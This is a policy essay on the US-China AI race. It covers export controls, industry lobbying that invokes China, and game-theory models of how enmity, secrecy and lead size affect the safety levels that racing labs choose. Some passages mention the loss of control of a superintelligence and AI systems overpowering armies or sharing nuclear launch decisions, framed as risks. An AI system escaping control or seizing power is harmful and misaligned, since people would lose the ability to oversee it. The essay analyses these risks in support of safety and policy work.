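Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business, both of which sell computing to the government. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, which opens the final report of March 2021, warned that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans". Datanami reported that the commissioners wanted Washington to double its spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and to stay two generations ahead of China in chips. But in the South China Morning Post, Xu Klein quoted their view that America could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology.

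Defence companies made similar arguments on their own behalf. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, according to Transformer. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a contract worth $249 million in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These companies benefited from the fear of China, but the Pentagon would have bought a good deal of AI anyway, so the figures don't show how much of the spending that fear caused.

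### Chip controls

The most important policy of this period limited what American companies could sell. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued two rules to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips, make its own and run supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which wrote the rules, justified them by citing China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses, and it named the Chinese government as its concern. These reasons do not depend on believing that AGI is near.

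Transformer argues that AGI was nevertheless part of the motive. It cites WIRED's reporting that a few officials did the key work, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic. ChatGPT appeared a month after the rules, and officials then increasingly discussed the idea that AGI might come soon and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. In January 2025, Axios journalists wrote that every private conversation with President Biden's senior staff came back to China.

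Their aim had also become more ambitious. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The Commerce Department tightened the rules substantially on 17 October 2023, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*.

Three years to the day after the first rules, a House committee on competition with the CCP asked for broader limits on exports of chipmaking machines to China. Such limits might cost toolmakers revenue. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) cites committee figures showing that in 2024 China provided as much as 44% of revenue at the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, and 36% at both the Dutch company ASML and the American company Applied Materials.

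CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that controls on chipmaking machines backfire because Chinese factories replace American machines with ones from China or third countries, and American manufacturers lose the revenue that pays for their research. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told Congress that the controls are one of America's most powerful tools and critical to its lead in AI. Both could be right, since a control can slow Chinese chipmakers for several years while giving them a reason to become independent. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 will care most about those years, while someone who expects it in 2050, or never, has more reason to worry about the industry China will have built by then.

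### Lobbying against regulation

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

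The website claims that delay would use up the lead, which is premise C3 of the futility argument. Whether this is true depends on the length of the delay. An American company can train its next model while it tests the current one, so the delays needn't add up. If testing takes two months and the best Chinese laboratory is six months behind, the company's released models would stay about four months ahead and its research six months ahead. The claim would be stronger if the bill had made companies stop training, or if testing had taken most of a year. China's own security assessments for chatbots did not stop DeepSeek from nearly catching up with OpenAI.

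DeepSeek's success then became an argument for deregulation. The company released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. R1 was good evidence that the race was close, but not that the order had slowed anyone down.

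Two months later OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. By Transformer's count, the proposals mentioned China more than 30 times, at least once for every policy OpenAI wanted. OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and let companies train on copyrighted work. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), which reproduces part of an OpenAI letter to the White House science office, calls the story of a race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading".

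The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan would remove regulatory barriers, discourage states from passing their own AI laws, and speed up data centre construction and government purchases of AI. It also includes stricter enforcement of chip controls, so it goes beyond what the industry asked for.

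Companies have since put money into elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It raised over $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that might help China gain superiority in AI. Meta set up two super PACs and also funds the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards and chip controls.

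The accusation has also become more personal. Zuckerberg said in 2018 that a careless rule might help Chinese companies. In 2026 Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that politicians who wanted more regulation were "walking right into it". A senator can answer Zuckerberg by showing that a rule would do little harm to American companies, but Kelly's claim is much harder to answer because evidence in favour of the rule can itself look like Chinese propaganda.

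### Selling chips and withholding them

Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that people in Washington can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The dispute over chips shows a limit to this, because both sides invoke China and they can't both get their way.

| Who | What they want | How it is meant to beat China | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fewer chip sales to China | Chinese laboratories have less computing power | Weaker competitors |
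| Nvidia | More chip sales abroad | The world depends on American technology | Revenue |
| OpenAI (2025) | Freedom to train on copyrighted work | American models learn from as much data as Chinese ones | Cheaper training data |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No SB 1047 | American companies keep their pace | Fewer duties for companies it invests in |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More military spending on AI | The Pentagon adopts AI before China's army does | Contracts |

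In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which allied democracies would build AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their rivals, and then offer AI's benefits to countries that joined them. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, calls export controls "misguided" and wants America to win by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks agrees, and says winning means that the world runs on American technology. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China into making its own.

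They disagree mainly about AGI. If it is a few years away and will give its owner lasting power, every advanced chip sold to China might help the CCP get there first, and Nvidia's market share will not matter much afterwards. If AI is more like electricity, there is no finish line, and winning mostly means selling the equipment. Sriram Krishnan, another of Trump's advisers, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Someone can therefore accept all of A4, that China is trying to take the lead and could succeed, and still not know whether to sell it chips.

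Beijing has refused most of Nvidia's H200 chips, which suggests that the Chinese government shares David Sacks's view that American chips would hold back China's own chip industry. But the refusal also means his policy may not work, because it depends on China buying the chips.

The government now has a financial interest as well. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that after the Trump administration approved sales of two less powerful chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, some former officials objected that it was trading national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue. The report also raises the question of whether taking a share of the proceeds would violate the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

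### Signs of a pretext

Everyone in the table benefits from the policy they recommend. But calling their argument a pretext means claiming that they want the policy for that benefit and would want it just as much if China were no threat. Outsiders can't observe their motives directly, but some evidence would help them judge whether that is true.

One sign that a warning about China is self-serving would be that the speaker's message changed when their interests did, while the facts about China stayed the same. Mark Zuckerberg courted Beijing until late 2017 and warned about Chinese companies in April 2018, when Congress was threatening to regulate Facebook. The timing looks bad, but he may have lost hope of getting into China and felt free to say what he thought, and Chinese internet companies were strong competitors by then.

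Another is a list of requests that are all justified by the same threat. OpenAI would probably have wanted free use of copyrighted books even if China had no AI industry. This suggests that it wanted some of these things before it cited China as the reason, though its case for more power stations could still be right. Stronger evidence would be private, such as internal messages in which executives dismissed the threat they described to Congress. The closest public example is Altman's reported failure to name a source, and that account is second-hand.

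A person who sincerely fears a Chinese lead should be willing to give something up to prevent one. Anthropic gave up customers when it barred companies with Chinese owners, although the ban also makes it harder for competitors to copy its models. Security may be a better test of sincerity. If spies stole a finished model, China could catch up in an afternoon, far faster than any safety law would allow. A company that warned about China while leaving its models easy to steal would be hard to believe.

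Even proof that someone is using China as a pretext wouldn't settle whether China is a threat. British aircraft makers profited from rearmament in the 1930s, when Germany really was preparing for war, and American missile makers had the same motive when they profited from a "missile gap" that did not exist. A company with something to sell will describe a threat whether or not there is one, so its word should count for very little, but anyone can check its reasons. Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake, so knowing their motives doesn't help anyone decide between them when they contradict each other.

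### Advocates with little to gain

Some people make the argument without an obvious reward. McGuire, who worked on export controls in government, now studies China at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and does not sell AI. The House committee's proposals would cost American toolmakers much of their income, though its members may gain votes by looking tough on Beijing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how the United States might build and secure a national programme, drawing on a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. It cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Seven years before that recommendation, Altman had reportedly said that China had such a project.

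Leopold Aschenbrenner's motives are harder to judge. Soon after he published *Situational Awareness*, he launched a hedge fund of the same name, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and mostly invests in energy, chips and data centres. The fund makes money if people build what he said America needed. But he published first, and someone who bets on his own forecast probably believes it, though the bet is not evidence that the forecast is right about the CCP.

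The same foundation has also funded different sides of the debate. Open Philanthropy, which aims to reduce catastrophic risks, funded several of the researchers whose ideas influenced Biden's policy. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its investigation. The investigation, based on a forthcoming academic paper, concludes that Silicon Valley has overstated the race and that the story of a race to decisive advantage is a "dangerous fiction". It documents very well who used the argument and what they asked for, but it is less conclusive about motives, and its writer concedes that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns.

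### How Beijing reads the American debate

In September 2026 Amodei asked AI companies to slow down, and the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, replied that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the party-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that both sides want to contain China, though most Americans saw their positions as opposed. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, who works at a trade research institute, thought that Americans expect other countries to do to them what they would do to others. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman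 for the Foreign Ministry, warned more generally against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

The article is right that Amodei asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay as the slowdown. "Containment" also isn't only a Chinese word for the policy. *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), from the American law firm Covington, described the 2022 rules as a new approach to "technology containment." But if both slowing down and speeding up are containment, it's hard to think of an American proposal that would count against the experts' theory. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Nvidia wants to sell China more chips. And the test of self-interest applies to the Global Times as well, because the party doesn't have to answer American warnings about AI if they are a trick.

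Chinese readers can find hostile intentions in American documents without the party's help. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Sacks is the only source for this remark by one unnamed person, but it is plausible. An official in Beijing who proposes a new test for AI models has to answer colleagues who can quote Washington's announcement that it is racing for dominance, much as Californian legislators had to respond to a website about China. The Chinese government's public response was less combative. Three days after the plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that countries should set up an international organisation to cooperate on AI.

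## How hostility and fear change the race

A warning that China must not win can change how carefully people build AI, whether or not the warning is true. Engineers who think a rival's success would be only slightly worse than their own have little reason to release a barely tested system. If they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster in their own laboratory, releasing the system starts to look sensible. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically, and researchers have since extended and disputed the model.

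### The enmity model

Each team in the model has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so skipping precautions buys speed. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values the possible results like this:

- its own safe win is worth 1;
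- a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*;
- a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing to build AI, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in AI, where people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *m*. When *m* is large, capability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

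If both teams choose the same *s*, each has an even chance of winning. Now one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

1. It wins some races that it would have lost very narrowly. The chance of such a race is *ε*/*m*.
2. In those races it replaces a rival's win, worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average, with its own, worth *s*. The difference is *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*m*.
3. In the half of races that it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/2.

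A team keeps cutting safety while the gain exceeds the loss. The gain and loss are equal when *se*/*m* = 1/2, so each team chooses *s* = *m*/(2*e*), or full safety if that is more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The paper's general formula for *n* teams, *s* = *m*/(*en*), gives the same answer when *n* is 2.

When *m* = 1, the risk of disaster is zero at *e* = 0.5, because both teams take every precaution. It rises to 37.5% at *e* = 0.8, where they choose *s* = 1/1.6 = 0.625, and to 50% at *e* = 1.

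These percentages are not forecasts, because the value of *m* is arbitrary and the model assumes that a team can remove all danger by taking enough care. Many people who work on alignment doubt that assumption. If anything carries over to the real world, it is that hostility may do no harm when it is mild but does a lot when it is strong.

### How words raise *e*

Enmity in this model is an opinion the teams hold, so changing that opinion changes the risk. An earlier section used invented values of 100 for a future under accountable American control and 60 for one under the CCP. With disaster valued at zero, *e* is 0.4 and both teams take every precaution. If a speaker persuades both sides that the other's victory would be worth only 20, *e* rises to 0.8 and the risk of disaster from zero to 37.5%, although the technology and the two governments have not changed.

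Some American officials talk as if *e* were close to 1. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That is almost exactly the trade in the model, a lower *s* for a better chance of winning. Hegseth was talking about military AI, and his speech does not set the laboratories' testing schedules, though his department buys AI from several of them.

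A high *e* can also be correct. If a Chinese victory really would mean permanent totalitarian rule, then valuing it at nearly zero is accurate, and the model is no reason to think better of the CCP. But in the model, a true belief about a rival can raise the danger just as much as a false one.

People can also lower *e* by making a rival's victory less threatening. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, merging teams into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. A believable promise from the likely winner to leave the loser alone, like the one Aschenbrenner wants America to make, should have a similar effect.

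### What the teams know

The paper's oddest result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the risk of disaster for two teams with *m* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak tries to compensate by skipping precautions. When both teams know everything, the stronger one always wins, but how safely it wins depends on its lead, *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the weaker team must cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ* to draw level. Winning at that level is worth *s* − *Δ* to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The weaker team therefore gives up once *Δ* is at least *se*, so the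 leader can choose a safety level as high as *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

When hostility (*e*) is 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. Halving *e* to 0.5 raises that level to 0.6. The link between lead and safety supports Aschenbrenner's argument that America needs a long lead so that it can use part of it for safety. But halving hostility raises the safety level as much as doubling the lead does, and it may be easier.

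The result about knowledge complicates the case for having governments inspect each other's laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also does harm, because it hinders trust. Their result also depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. If a small lead makes victory only somewhat more likely, knowledge can calm a race, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. Those who discover that they are close may still cut safety drastically.

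Extra teams usually make matters worse. With no knowledge of capability, *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk is 80% with five teams, compared with 50% with two. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *m* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team rarely beats four others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. A contest among several American and several Chinese laboratories may therefore be more dangerous than a simple race between two countries.

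### When a lead or a safety advance helps

In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which two states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a powerful version of the technology, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Most of the factors the paper varies can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the other factors. Greater enmity between the states, however, either raises the risk or has no effect.

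A big lead reduces the risk if the two states are only moderately hostile, or if the trailing state has so little chance of winning that it doesn't take the gamble. If they are very hostile and the trailing state could still win, it cuts corners on safety, and the leader may do so in response. In that case, the risk falls if the trailing state catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the situation to the end of a running race, when a runner who is slightly behind is most tempted to cheat.

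This complicates Anthropic's wish for a lead of 12 to 24 months. A longer American lead makes everyone safer if China's laboratories would see that gap as impossible to close, but it may be the most dangerous lead to hold if they would think a reckless sprint could close it. We can't use the model to determine which case applies, because nobody knows how many months of AI progress correspond to "within reach".

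Better safety research can also backfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a powerful AI weapon with a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker one with a 2% chance, and it deploys the weaker one. Its researchers then find a way to cut the 20% to 8%. The government decides the powerful weapon is now worth the risk and deploys it, which raises the chance of disaster from 2% to 8%. Cutting the figure to 1% would have made a disaster less likely. According to Stafford and colleagues, there is a point after which every further advance reduces the risk, and hostile states reach it sooner than friendly ones. Hostile states would have deployed the dangerous weapon anyway, so making it safer is less likely to cause them to switch to it.

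*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that could also keep a laggard out of the race. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they do not build bombs. When the prize for being first is large, the bargain holds only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard.

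More recent models put more weight on the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms share a risk of disaster. The firms can race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough, because each would then bring disaster on itself. Holding back is harder when capabilities are hidden, which supports openness and counts against the 2013 result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could also lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

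A government that expects its AI to be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to develop it first, so confidence in its own carefulness can speed up the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a version of this the "Saviour's Trap". An American who hurries because they believe Chinese laboratories are reckless may already be in this trap.

### Players who see their rivals cheat

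*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) put pairs of people into a simple race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

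Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. In further analysis, players whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had nearly twice the odds of choosing it themselves. Players who had fallen behind also seemed readier to take risks, though that evidence is borderline.

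Both findings need confirmation, because the team looked for them after its planned tests had failed. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an escaped AI system would hurt everyone. Because nobody told the players that their rival was wicked or dangerous, the experiment doesn't test the effect of race talk. It does suggest that people can become reckless without such talk, once they see someone else being reckless.

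The models of careless laboratories leave out the danger of war, which does arise in war games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about advanced AI. Players usually made the Chinese government at least as careful about safety as the American one, and both were more careful than the companies. Yet good safety work often made no difference in the end, because a losing state started a war to stop its rival from locking in its own values. Players risk nothing real, so they may be quicker to fight than a government would be. But if hostility can cause a war even when every laboratory is careful, a high *e* is more dangerous than the 2013 model implies.

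### The security dilemma

States can also frighten each other without meaning to. In a security dilemma, one state acts to defend itself, another sees a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Bunkers are clearly defensive, but tanks can be used to defend a border or to cross it. Data centres are ambiguous in the same way, because a satellite photograph won't show whether their chips are doing civilian or military work.

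In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles. Tests of its abilities are often wrong, so two governments could both believe they were ahead, or both believe they were about to lose. Even a groundless fear of a disarming first strike could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis. A weaker state might hand part of the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system, so that it could still retaliate if an attack killed its leaders.

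The enmity model gives a rough idea of how fear on one side affects the other. Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams are equally hostile, but the same method works when they are not. If *m* = 1 and both teams have an enmity of *e* = 0.5, both take every precaution. If only the first team's enmity then rises to 1, that team cuts its safety to about 0.68 in the new equilibrium. The second team is no more hostile than before, but it cuts its own safety to about 0.78 because its rival is now faster and more likely to cause a disaster. The risk of disaster rises from zero to about 28%. If the second team then takes the first team's haste as a sign of bad intentions, its own enmity rises too, and the risk climbs towards 50%.

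The contest over chips already looks a little like a security dilemma. In 2022 the United States subsidised chip factories at home, barred subsidised companies from building the most advanced kind in China, and restricted exports. China's government was investing heavily in its own chipmakers. Officials on each side could call their own measures defensive and cite the other side's as the reason. Misunderstanding is only part of the problem, though, because the United States did intend to slow China down.

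### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), were among the early writers to treat the story of a race as a danger in itself. They acknowledged that the story reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals. They considered the risks of both the narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that might encourage cooperation.

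Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) went further. Transformer reports his view that the story of a race to decisive advantage could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and quotes him as saying, "The world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction."

1. American leaders say that they are racing China to AGI, and they spend money and drop safety rules accordingly.
2. Chinese leaders, who had mostly wanted AI for economic growth, conclude that Washington is after permanent dominance.
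3. They put the state's chips and scientists into a race of their own.
4. Americans point to this as proof that they were right.

Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", meaning that it leads people to act in ways that make it true. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reviews work by critics who make much the same argument about military AI.

There is plenty of evidence for the first step and some for the second. For example, a Chinese participant in Shanghai told Samm Sacks that the American plan made it harder to argue for safety rules. The third step hasn't clearly happened. Altman was reportedly warning of a Chinese crash programme in 2017, and nine years later Beijing still hasn't pooled its chips. The mention of AGI in its latest Five-Year Plan could just as easily be a response to better AI as to American talk.

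So far the prophecy of a race has come true mostly in America. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the race to AGI as one among mainly American companies. China's slow response is some evidence that race talk is fairly harmless, but it is weaker evidence because such talk was less prominent in 2017 than it is now.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

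Defenders of racing often reply that hostile talk hardly matters because the incentives already push states to race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A state that pauses for safety falls behind at once, while the harm from misalignment comes later, if it comes at all. States therefore do as little on safety as they can get away with.

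Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind racing but argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower every army on earth, a rival has good reason to steal it or attack the project. Losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other, and the few people who controlled it could overpower their own government. Good security doesn't solve the problem. Spies who get into the project can erase its lead, but keeping them out gives the rival more reason to use force.

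They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They value mutual restraint at 10 for each state and a race between both at 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the state that held back, but that would contradict their own definition.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. It should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above one-ninth, about 11%.

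A state needs so little trust to hold back because Katzke and Futerman make winning alone worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would have to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether winning alone would be better than a world where nobody builds superintelligence. Anyone who expects the winner to keep control of its AI, avoid a war and stay a democracy will think winning is better, but Katzke and Futerman doubt all three.

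Hostility also affects whether a state builds superintelligence or holds back. In one example, an American government is about to build it and sees a 10% chance of losing control. The government also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if America holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. But suppose it considered Chinese dominance only 40% as bad as a loss of control, and thought China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If a loss of control counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm from holding back would be 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.092, against 0.1 from building, so America would do slightly better to hold back.

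*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, also disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It adds that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, *p* depends partly on what American officials do, and isn't a fixed fact about China that they have to guess.

### What would remain without the talk

OpenAI would have chased Google, and Anthropic would have chased OpenAI, even if nobody had mentioned China. These companies want customers, money and the best researchers, and their leaders want to be first. Armies would want better drones anyway. Arbel and Tokson concede that normal competition would continue if politicians stopped talking about a race, but they think companies would then take more time to test their systems, if only to avoid lawsuits. That seems plausible for harms that lead to lawsuits. It is less convincing for the loss of control of a superintelligence,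 because there might be no courts left afterward.

Keeping quiet about a real threat also does harm. A laboratory that doesn't expect Chinese spies won't guard its models, and voters who hear nothing about the CCP's use of surveillance can't object when companies in their own country supply the cameras.

The enmity model can quantify the danger of acting as if a rival were friendlier than it is. Suppose two teams are at *e* = 1 and *m* = 1, each with its safety at 0.5, and one decides to trust the other and raises its safety to 1. If the other team doesn't notice and stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. If the other team does notice, its best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. The risk of disaster then drops to 12%, and the careful team's chance of a safe win rises from 25% to 33%. The rival's chance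 of a safe win more than doubles, to 54%. So as long as the rival can see its precautions, the careful team comes out ahead, even if it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

The action recommended in a warning probably matters more than whether the warning mentions China. Two people equally worried about the CCP could recommend different things, one that a laboratory lock up its model because the CCP may steal it, and the other that the laboratory skip tests because the CCP may win the race. Locking up the model requires some money and inconvenience, but only skipping tests lowers *s* and makes an accident more likely.

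### Evidence about voters

No well-known experiment seems to test whether race framing makes people less willing to support AI regulation or cooperation with China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. Its survey found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules for AI to national ones, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

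The difference may arise because people in the two countries with the strongest AI industries expect their own governments to manage well enough alone, rather than because of the rivalry. In the same survey, respondents who saw AI as more of a risk were more supportive of putting safety ahead of innovation. Again, this is only a correlation, and the survey didn't vary how it described China.

Researchers could test this properly and cheaply by giving randomly chosen people a short article about AI, half of the copies including a paragraph on the danger of a Chinese victory, and then asking everyone about mandatory safety testing and a treaty with Beijing. Running the same test on officials and laboratory managers would be more useful because they have much more influence over *s* than voters do, but they would be harder to recruit and might guess the study's purpose.

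## Whether one side can slow down

A country that slows its AI laboratories to prevent an accident makes it more likely that its rival wins. To decide whether to accept that risk, the country has to compare a rival's victory with extinction. Anyone who recommends racing or slowing down has taken a view on that comparison, though few people put a number on it.

### Weighing a rival's victory against extinction

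If extinction has a value of 0 and a safe win by one's own side has a value of 1, then a safe win by the rival has some value *v*, which equals 1 − *e* in the enmity model. With the invented values used earlier for American and Chinese rule, *v* would be 0.6.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing carries a 30% risk of extinction, and that if everyone survives, one's own side wins 80% of the time. Slowing down halves the risk to 15% but cuts the chance of winning to 50%. The expected values are:

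- racing: 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) = 0.56 + 0.14*v*;
- slowing: 0.85 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) = 0.425 + 0.425*v*.

The two options are equally good when *v* is about 0.47, and racing is better than slowing only when *v* is lower. If racing carries a 60% risk instead, it is worth 0.32 + 0.08*v*, and slowing is better unless *v* is below about −0.3.

| | *v* = 0.6 | *v* = 0.2 | *v* = 0 | *v* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
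| Racing, 30% risk | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Racing, 60% risk | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Slowing, 15% risk | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

A negative *v* means that the rival's victory would be worse than extinction. Someone might believe this if they expected the winner to keep vast numbers of people or conscious machines in torment forever. Researchers call such outcomes s-risks, short for risks of astronomical suffering. Ordinary repression is not enough to make *v* negative, since most people who live under dictatorships would rather live than die, and people in China rate their lives about as highly as South Koreans do. Anyone who puts *v* below zero also has to accept that it would be better for the rival's AI to kill everyone than for the rival to win.

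The calculation counts every win by one's own side as 1, although some of those wins could end in a dictatorship at home, and this makes racing look better than it is. It also assumes that the risk of extinction doesn't depend on who wins. If a rival that overtakes a slower America still brings a 30% risk, slowing is worth 0.425 + 0.35*v*, and racing is better whenever *v* is below about 0.64. Someone who accepts the recklessness argument therefore has a stronger case for racing. The calculation also leaves out the rival's own decision, and if both governments decide to race, the risk may be well above 30%.

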